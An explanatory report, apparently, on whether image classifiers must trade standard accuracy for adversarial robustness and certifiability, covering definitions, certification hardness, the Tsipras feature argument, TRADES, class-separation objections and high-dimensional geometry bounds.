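# Must a classifier trade accuracy for robustness and certifiability?

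## Accuracy, robustness and certifiability defined

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. An accurate classifier labels ordinary inputs correctly. A robust one still gives the right answer when someone changes the input slightly, even if they choose the most damaging small change. A certifiable one lets its owner prove, with reasonable effort, that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Improving one of these properties in a trained neural network has usually weakened another, and many researchers have concluded that this conflict is inherent in the problem. But Mangal, Leino and colleagues argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that one classifier can in principle have all three properties, provided that inputs from different classes are at least some minimum distance apart.

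In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Nobody can see the difference, but the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", according to the caption under the picture's reprint in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Researchers call an input like the altered copy an adversarial example.

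Random noise of the same size would do far less. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, and moved it in that direction. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves by only ε. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 0.25, it equals the effect of flipping 196 pixels of average weight from black to white.

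### Standard and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Defining robust accuracy requires a limit on how much an adversary may change an input. This limit is the perturbation radius, ε, and it is measured in a chosen norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length. For example, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 is a change of size 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm and 7 in the ℓ2 norm.

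Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the perturbation radius ε. For a classifier f and a random input x with true label y, it is the probability that f(x′) = y for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Robust accuracy equals standard accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows.

The gap can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of images perturbed with ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm, though people can still read digits altered that much.

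Other authors use "robustness" for other quantities. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three definitions, which compare the classifier's answer on the changed input with the true label of the original, the classifier's own answer on the original, or the true label of the changed input. Liu attributes some apparent contradictions in the literature to confusing them. Robust accuracy as defined above uses the true label of the original, which makes sense only while ε is too small for the change to turn a real 3 into a real 7.

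### What attacks and certificates measure

An input has too many neighbours to test them all, so nobody knows the exact robust accuracy of most networks, but two kinds of evidence bound it from above and below.

An attack is a search for a change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it. A classifier's empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still labels correctly after a fixed set of attacks. This is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where those failed. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs altered by an attack. One of their MNIST networks had erred on 89.4% of attacked images; after adversarial training, a larger version erred on 17.9%. Its empirical robust accuracy was therefore 82.1% against that one attack, a quick single-step method, and might have been lower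 against a stronger one.

The lower bound comes from a certifier, a procedure that takes an input and returns yes if it has proved that no change within the radius alters the classifier's answer. A certifier is sound if it never errs when it returns yes. It is complete if it returns yes at every robust input. Either property alone is trivial to get: a procedure that always returns no is sound, and one that always returns yes is complete. The share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that a sound certifier also proves robust is the certified accuracy. Therefore

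certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ standard accuracy.

A network might label 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks then make it misclassify 300 of those, and a certifier proves that 450 of the remaining 600 are robust. The robust accuracy on this test set is therefore between 45% and 60%. Each of the other 150 images may be robust in a way the certifier could not prove, or vulnerable in a way the attacks missed.

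Soundness proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so a certified lower bound is only reliable if its implementation is too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the code of one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images, but the researchers found adversarial examples inside the certified radius.

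Even a flawless certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a certificate at that image guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. A classifier that gives every input the same label can be certified at every input, for any radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified, so computing it requires test data with known labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see a security risk in the word "guaranteed", because users may expect more from it than a certificate provides.

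### Robust without proof, provable without robustness

Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, and the MNIST classifier shows that a model can be perfectly certifiable but hardly robust. Its decision depends on the sign of a weighted sum. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can move that sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and some change moves it by exactly that much. One comparison therefore determines whether an input is robust, so the certifier is both sound and complete. At ε = 0.25, it certifies only about 1% of the correctly classified images because the rest are not robust. The classifier's margins, the gaps between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score, are tiny compared with how much an adversary can change them.

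A network can also resist every change within the radius without anyone being able to prove it in practice. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) points out that, in principle, one can certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the radius. But if each pixel of a 784-pixel image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^784 images to check, a number with 375 digits. "Certifiable" therefore has to mean provable with a feasible amount of computation; otherwise every robust classifier would be certifiable.

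Exact proofs have been studied most for ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z), passing on positive numbers and turning negative ones into zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. For robustness in the ℓ∞ norm, this means deciding whether any image within ε of a given image gets a different label. If someone supplies such an input, it can be checked quickly, but a method that always decided the question quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

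Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each of which requires that at least one of three statements be true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is, so a single ReLU checks a clause. Add up the results for all the clauses, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment of true and false solves the whole puzzle. Whoever can decide quickly whether the network ever produces that output can solve 3-SAT quickly.

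Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their repair also shows why the problem is hard. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a standard algorithm answers the question quickly, but the number of on/off patterns doubles with each ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 10^90 patterns. Katz and colleagues worked on networks of this size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and still proved several of their properties because the search could ignore most of the ReLUs.

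Strictly, certification is the problem of deciding whether no bad input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) therefore classes it as coNP-complete, since the opposite problem, deciding whether a bad input does exist, is NP-complete. Many papers call both problems "NP-complete", but the practical consequences are the same.

Certification can remain hard in the worst case even if an approximation is enough, or if random noise is added to the network's weights. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 radius for a network with n neurons. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates.) A little random noise might make hard networks easy to verify if their hardness depended on finely tuned weights, but Soltanalian (2026),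 in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, rules out any general guarantee that it will, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

All of this concerns the worst network an opponent could construct. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Exact verifiers also keep improving, and eight teams entered the annual competition described in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Still, Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 competition results in which leading tools could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network. In practice, "robust but unprovable" tends to mean that the proof cannot be completed in time.

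Efficient certifiers give up completeness and stay sound. There are four main families:

- Interval bounds carry a lowest and highest possible value for every unit through the network, layer by layer.
- Convex relaxations replace the bent graph of each ReLU with a simpler region that contains it, and solve the easier problem that results.
- Lipschitz bounds compare the margin with the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input.
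- Randomised smoothing classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and a large enough majority yields a certificate that holds with high probability.

Often the network is also trained to be easier to certify. Certified training does this by optimising a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

### Two meanings of "trade-off"

People who say that robustness reduces accuracy may mean either of two things. The weaker claim is a ceiling effect, in which the best achievable robust accuracy is lower than the best achievable standard accuracy, though one classifier may achieve both. The stronger claim, and the only one that forces a choice, is a conflict of optima, in which the classifier with the best standard accuracy is not the one with the best robust accuracy.

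In a simple example, two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with unit variance in every direction. The two means lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 2 from it. The natural boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to the line joining the means. An input lands on the correct side with probability Φ(2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so the standard accuracy is 97.7%.

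Suppose an adversary can move each input by up to ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The best move is straight toward the boundary, so an input stays correctly classified only if it starts on the correct side, more than 0.5 from the boundary. The probability of this is Φ(2 − 0.5) = Φ(1.5), so robust accuracy is 93.3%. Another 4.4% of inputs are classified correctly without the attack but lie within 0.5 of the boundary.

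*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that no other boundary gives better robust accuracy. The adversary widens the region of error by ε on all sides. Among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a straight boundary) gains the least probability from this widening, so curved boundaries cannot help. For straight boundaries, the adversary has the same effect as moving both means 0.5 closer to the origin, to +1.5 and −1.5, and the best boundary is still midway between them. The adversary therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy, but training for standard accuracy also gives the best robust accuracy if it finds the best boundary.

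Unequal class sizes change this. Dobriban and colleagues give an example in which the class means are at distance 1 from the origin, ε is again 0.5, and one class has 20% of the inputs. Their formulas give the following figures.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best boundary for standard accuracy | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Best boundary for robust accuracy | 86.3% | 81.4% |
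| Always answer with the commoner class | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The adversary in effect halves the distance between the means. This makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the best classifier relies more on the fact that one class is four times as common as the other. Its boundary moves from 0.69 to 1.39 on the rarer class's side, past that class's mean. No single boundary is therefore best both with and without an attack. The conflict is somewhat odd, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack does worse under attack than one that always predicts the more common class.

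In that example the data are to blame. When a trained network loses accuracy as it gains robustness, the cause may lie in any of five places:

- The data distribution may force the loss. Then, as Dobriban and colleagues stress of their own example, it remains whatever the training method, the computing power, the number of examples or the type of network.
- The finite sample may be too small, if a robust classifier takes more examples to learn than an accurate one.
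- The class of networks may contain an accurate function but none that is also robust, or none that is also easy to certify. A linear classifier, for instance, cannot stay flat around each training point and still give different points different scores.
- The training algorithm may fail to find a good network that exists.
- The certifier may miss robust inputs, and so understate what the network can do. Mangal and colleagues discuss a further worry, that training a network to suit an incomplete certifier constrains it too much and damages its accuracy and its actual robustness.

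A conflict in the data would be permanent. The other four causes depend on the number of examples, the size of the network and the quality of the method available. The rest of this report is about which of the five explains the losses in trained networks.

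## The argument that useful but fragile features force a trade-off

The best-known argument that the data force a trade-off concerns the features a classifier relies on. A feature is any quantity computed from the input that helps predict the label, such as the brightness of a pixel or how furry an animal looks. A robust feature stays predictive when an adversary makes small changes to the input. A fragile feature (most papers say "non-robust") is useful on ordinary inputs, but a small change can make it indicate the wrong label. If fragile features carry information that the robust ones lack, a classifier must either use them and be vulnerable or ignore them and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which no classifier can avoid this trade-off.

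### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their distribution the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d features are independent Gaussian variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, ηy, but a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%. In general, this probability is Φ(η√d), so averaging gives more than 99% accuracy whenever η is at least 3/√d.

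Now suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2η. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would under the opposite label, and the sign of their average matches the true label only 0.13% of the time. The same attack hardly affects x₁, which would have to move by more than 1 to change sign.

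*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines this contrast formally. It rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then calls the feature useful if its average product with the label is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each input. This change lowers the average for x₁ from 0.90 to 0.84, so x₁ is robustly useful. It lowers the average for a weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so that feature is useful but not robustly useful.

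### Why high accuracy rules out robustness

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this cannot help much. If the adversary's radius ε is at least 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p).

An input is *consistent* if x₁ and the weak features point to the same label, and *conflicting* if they don't. The weak features point to +1 if their means are +η. Without an attack, they always point to the true label, so an input is consistent with probability p and conflicting with probability 1 − p. Under the attack, they always point to the wrong label, so these probabilities swap. Nothing else changes, so the classifier can't distinguish an attacked input from an ordinary one.

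Let a be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak features on a consistent input, and b the same probability on a conflicting input. Answering against them is always wrong without the attack and always right under it. Therefore

standard error = pa + (1 − p)b,

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)a + pb.

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives p²a/(1 − p) + pb. Since p is at least 1/2, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p). Robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under any one attack, so the same bound applies to it.

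For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. Conflicting inputs are 19 times as common under attack as without it, so each percentage point of standard accuracy that the classifier gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

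| Classifier (p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible for standard accuracy | 99.95% | below 0.6% |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |

This is a conflict of optima, and a far more severe one than in the example with unequal class sizes.

### Why more data do not help

The proof covers every function of the input, including the one that somebody with perfect knowledge of the distribution would choose. That classifier adds up the evidence from all the features, giving x₁ a weight of ln 19, or about 2.9, and each weak feature a weight of 2η. The weak features together contribute about 18 on average, enough to outweigh x₁ almost every time. This classifier makes the fewest possible mistakes on ordinary inputs, but the attack defeats it on more than 99% of them. Training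 on more examples brings a learner closer to this classifier, so more data does not remove the vulnerability.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that adversarial training changes the outcome for a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier. They assumed unlimited data, η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Under these conditions, ordinary training gives the classifier standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives it accuracy p on both measures. A weak feature with weight w adds only ηw to the average margin, but the adversary can subtract εw, which is at least twice as much. Adversarial training therefore sets these weights to zero.

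Gaussian features with unequal variances can produce a milder conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best classifiers for two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best weights are Σ⁻¹μ without an adversary and (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ against an adversary limited in the ℓ2 norm, where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with ε. If the features are independent, this adds τ to each variance. The addition matters most for features with low variance, so a feature with a small mean and a tiny variance loses most of its weight. If all the variances are equal, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the boundary doesn't move, which is why the earlier example with equal class sizes had no conflict.

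Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, another has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and ε is 0.3. By Kumano's formula, the best standard classifier has 99.98% standard accuracy and 86.5% robust accuracy, while the best robust classifier has 99.4% and 97.1%. Robustness lowers standard accuracy by about half a percentage point here, and again more data would not remove the loss. Kumano proves that adversarial training can lower standard accuracy "even in the infinite-data limit" for a simplified transformer that learns each new task from examples in its input. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

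### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem is about an invented distribution, so Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and part of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. With few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and then adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

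Their explanation is that altered images act as extra training data, which keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the sample when examples are scarce. With plentiful examples, an ordinary network learns to use the fragile features well, and adversarial training stops it from relying on them.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the loss grew with the radius of the attack used in training. These are their results for the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where a pixel value can change in steps of 1/255:

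| Radius ε | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Empirical robust accuracy after adversarial training | Empirical robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.2%. Training on half ordinary and half altered images recovered some of the lost standard accuracy, reaching 84.7% at ε = 8/255, but empirical robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. On MNIST, by contrast, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 did not reduce standard accuracy (99.4%, against 99.3% with ordinary training), and at ε = 0.3 standard accuracy was still 97.4%.

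These curves fit the theory, but they stop at the size of the existing datasets. They can't show whether the gap on CIFAR-10 would persist with a hundred times more images, and for some other distributions it would vanish.

A smaller experiment tested the mechanism more directly by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with each pixel as a feature. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training was then limited to the most strongly correlated pixels, and weaker ones were gradually added. Beyond a certain point, adding pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts. With only a few strong pixels, ordinary training even produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.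 But a linear classifier of pixels is already close to the theoretical model, so the result is weaker evidence about deep networks.

### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approached the conflict through the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. They wrote the robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, as a sum:

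robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary. In the earlier example with two equally common Gaussian classes, the boundary error is 4.4%, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong only under attack.

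This equation is true of every classifier by definition, so it can't prove a trade-off. One classifier may have less of both errors than another. Zhang and colleagues give an example where lowering one error raises the other. They spread the inputs evenly over the line from 0 to 1, cut the line into bands of width ε and gave the bands alternating labels. A classifier that follows the bands makes no errors on ordinary inputs, but every point lies within ε of the edge of its band, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

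No classifier can do better than this against the adversary. Two points exactly ε apart always have opposite labels. To be robustly correct at the first, a classifier must give the first point's label at both, which makes it wrong at the second. A classifier can therefore be robustly correct at no more than half of all points.

Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method, TRADES. For each training input x with label y, it minimises

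L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f gives the network's output, L is a smooth penalty for disagreement, and the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The first term reduces natural error. The second penalises any difference between the output at x and the output at its worst neighbour, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It doesn't use the label at all, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. In practice an attack finds an approximate maximum.

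The number 1/λ controls the trade-off. In the example with bands, a value near zero gives the classifier that follows the bands, and a very large value gives the constant one. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) in the ℓ∞ norm, Zhang and colleagues measured the following.

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
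| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further point of robust accuracy requires giving up more standard accuracy. The first step raises empirical robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers standard accuracy by about 4, while the second raises robust accuracy by 6 and lowers standard accuracy by about 5. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, standard accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of settings.

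Varying 1/λ shows the trade-off for only one network and one training method. A larger network trained with 1/λ = 6 reached 84.9% standard and 56.6% empirical robust accuracy, beating the smaller network's result at 1/λ = 5 on both measures. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the larger network's robust accuracy only to 56.4%. A trade-off fixed by the data would limit all networks, and these measurements don't show where that limit would be.

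### The objection that the classes overlap

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reject the conclusion that the data force the trade-off in image classification. Their coauthors include Hongyang Zhang, first author on the TRADES paper. They object that the classes in the Tsipras distribution aren't ε-separated. Classes are ε-separated when any two possible inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. In the Tsipras distribution, the first feature is sometimes wrong and a Gaussian variable can take any value, so the same input can occur with either label. In the example with bands, the classes touch.

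Mangal and colleagues add that it is odd to ask for robustness on such a distribution, because robustness assumes that a small change leaves the correct answer unchanged. In the Tsipras distribution, an attack of size 2η makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Even someone who knew the distribution would change their answer if they didn't know about the attack. In the example with bands, the attack moves an input to a place where the other label is correct.

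The theorem depends on the overlap. If p were 1, the first feature alone would give perfect standard and robust accuracy for any ε below 1, and the bound δp/(1 − p) would impose no limit. Yang and colleagues prove in general that ε-separated classes allow a classifier both perfectly accurate and robust, and they measured such separation in several image datasets.

Mangal and colleagues also say that without ε-separation there is always an inherent trade-off. That is too strong if it means that the classifier that is most accurate without an attack must differ from the one that is most accurate under attack. The two equally common Gaussian classes with equal variances overlap, yet the same boundary is best in both cases. Separation therefore isn't necessary to avoid a conflict, though it is sufficient.

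Yang and colleagues also point out that the bound only applies when ε is at least 2η, the full distance between the class means in each weak feature. At ε = η/2, the average of the weak features is still right 93.3% of the time. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows more generally that, when ε is small and the family of classifiers is rich enough, the boundary of a robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε from the best standard boundary, or of order ε if that boundary is regular enough. For a fixed distribution, the displacement therefore goes to zero as ε does. This is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which always assumes an adversary strong enough to swap the classes' weak features.

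### The reply that networks use fragile features anyway

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that people, who seem to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They also argue that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, a trained network may get its accuracy from fragile features. Robust training then stops the network from using those features, and accuracy falls.

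Their own distribution, with p set to 1, illustrates the first half of this reply. If a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of ordinary training (gradient descent on the logistic loss), each weight becomes proportional to the feature's average product with the label, which is 1 for x₁ and 0.03 for each weak feature. Together, the 10,000 weak features outweigh x₁ by 9 to 1. The classifier is right on 99.96% of ordinary inputs but on fewer than 1% at ε = 0.06. This fragility comes from the training, because a classifier using x₁ alone would be perfect on both. With unlimited data, continued training would eventually shift the decision to x₁.

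The evidence that real networks behave like this comes mainly from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly the whole new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

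When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images and 10% for guessing. A little information from robust features may have leaked into this training set. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the result of a second version, in which each class always received the same wrong label. Anything a person could see in those images trained the network toward the wrong answer, but it still reached 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

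Some fragility has other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* cites adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that a network should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from useful features. Fragile features may also help only on data like the training set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that suppressing them lowered accuracy on images from the same source as the training data, but relying on them lowered accuracy on images from a different distribution.

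The second half of the reply, that robust training must then lower accuracy, needs a further assumption. The relabelling experiment proves that fragile features carry information about the label, but the data force a loss of accuracy only if the robust features lack that information, which the experiment doesn't prove. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still uses the Tsipras distribution to explain the trade-off, and lists as an open question whether robust training can avoid losing useful fragile features. If the classes in real images are separated, the answer depends on whether a network can find robust features to replace the fragile ones,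 given its size, training examples and training method.

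## The argument that high dimension makes fragility unavoidable

Separating the classes removes the conflict in the Tsipras distribution, but another argument for unavoidable fragility can work even when the classes don't overlap. It starts from the number of dimensions of an input, one for each pixel value. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost every input may be close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the classifier makes only a few mistakes.

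### A small step reaches almost everything

On a globe, the cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface begins at about 78° north, far from most of the surface. A sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions is the set of points whose 500 squared coordinates add up to 1. On this sphere, the cap that covers 1% of the surface begins at about 6° north.

The squared coordinates average 1/500, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√500, or about 0.045. Each coordinate of a random point is nearly Gaussian, with this standard deviation. Let the first coordinate be the height above the equator. A Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104. A typical point has a height close to zero, so it lies only about 0.10 from the cap, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. A step of 0.1 reaches the cap from 46% of the sphere,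 and a step of 0.2 from 98%. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, where a region's measure is its share of the probability.

A classifier's errors can take any shape, but a single cap is the best one for the defender. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, a cap grows least, of all regions covering a given share of the sphere, when widened by a fixed distance. If the errors form two opposite caps of 0.5% each, a step of 0.1 reaches them from 73% of the sphere, compared with 46% for a single 1% cap. The figures for the single cap are therefore the best that any classifier with 1% errors on this sphere can achieve. Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

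### Separated classes and imperfect classifiers

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to identify which sphere a point is on. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a boundary at distance 1.15 from the centre classifies every point correctly, even if the point is moved by less than 0.15.

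Their theorem assumes that points are uniformly distributed over each sphere and that the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner one. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and n is the number of dimensions. By the same geometry, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy on the inner sphere has at most about 15% robust accuracy there at ε = 0.15.

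One classifier has perfect standard accuracy and is robust up to that radius, so this is neither a ceiling effect nor a conflict of optima. The theorem shows that a classifier that makes a modest number of mistakes cannot be robust. Robustness on the spheres therefore requires the last few points of standard accuracy, whereas in the Tsipras distribution gaining those points destroys robustness.

Trained networks had trouble eliminating every error. One network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. At an error rate of one in ten million, the theorem's maximum for that average is about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest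 error was close to the theoretical maximum.

A simpler network shows how errors can be rare but still lie close to correctly classified inputs. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates, and compares the sum with 1. It is correct everywhere only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside this range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random points because the effects of the wrong weights averaged out. An adversary can undo the averaging by shifting the input toward a few badly weighted directions. When the same network was trained on 50 million points, with fresh points throughout, all 500 weights fell within the range and it had no adversarial examples. The earlier fragility therefore came from the limited training sample.

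Robustness also depends on the learning method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between points, while the nearest-neighbour rule fails. A random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from other random points on that sphere but only about 1.64 from points on the inner one, so its nearest neighbours usually have the wrong label.

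*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to a wider family of distributions, including Gaussians with unequal variances. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to networks with random weights, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) describes it as an assumption behind lower bounds on network size.

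### Bounds that apply even to perfect classifiers

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the argument. The version for spheres starts from a region where the classifier makes errors, so it doesn't apply to a classifier without errors. The other version starts from the regions where the classifier assigns each label, and it applies even to perfect classifiers.

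Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved the second version for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Such an image is a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel. They assume that each class has a probability density with a finite maximum U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The share of its inputs that are either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of another label is at least

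1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A change of length 1 is tiny compared with the diagonal of the cube, which has length 28 for 784-pixel images. It is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. The theorem therefore rules out robust classification of classes that fill the cube fairly evenly.

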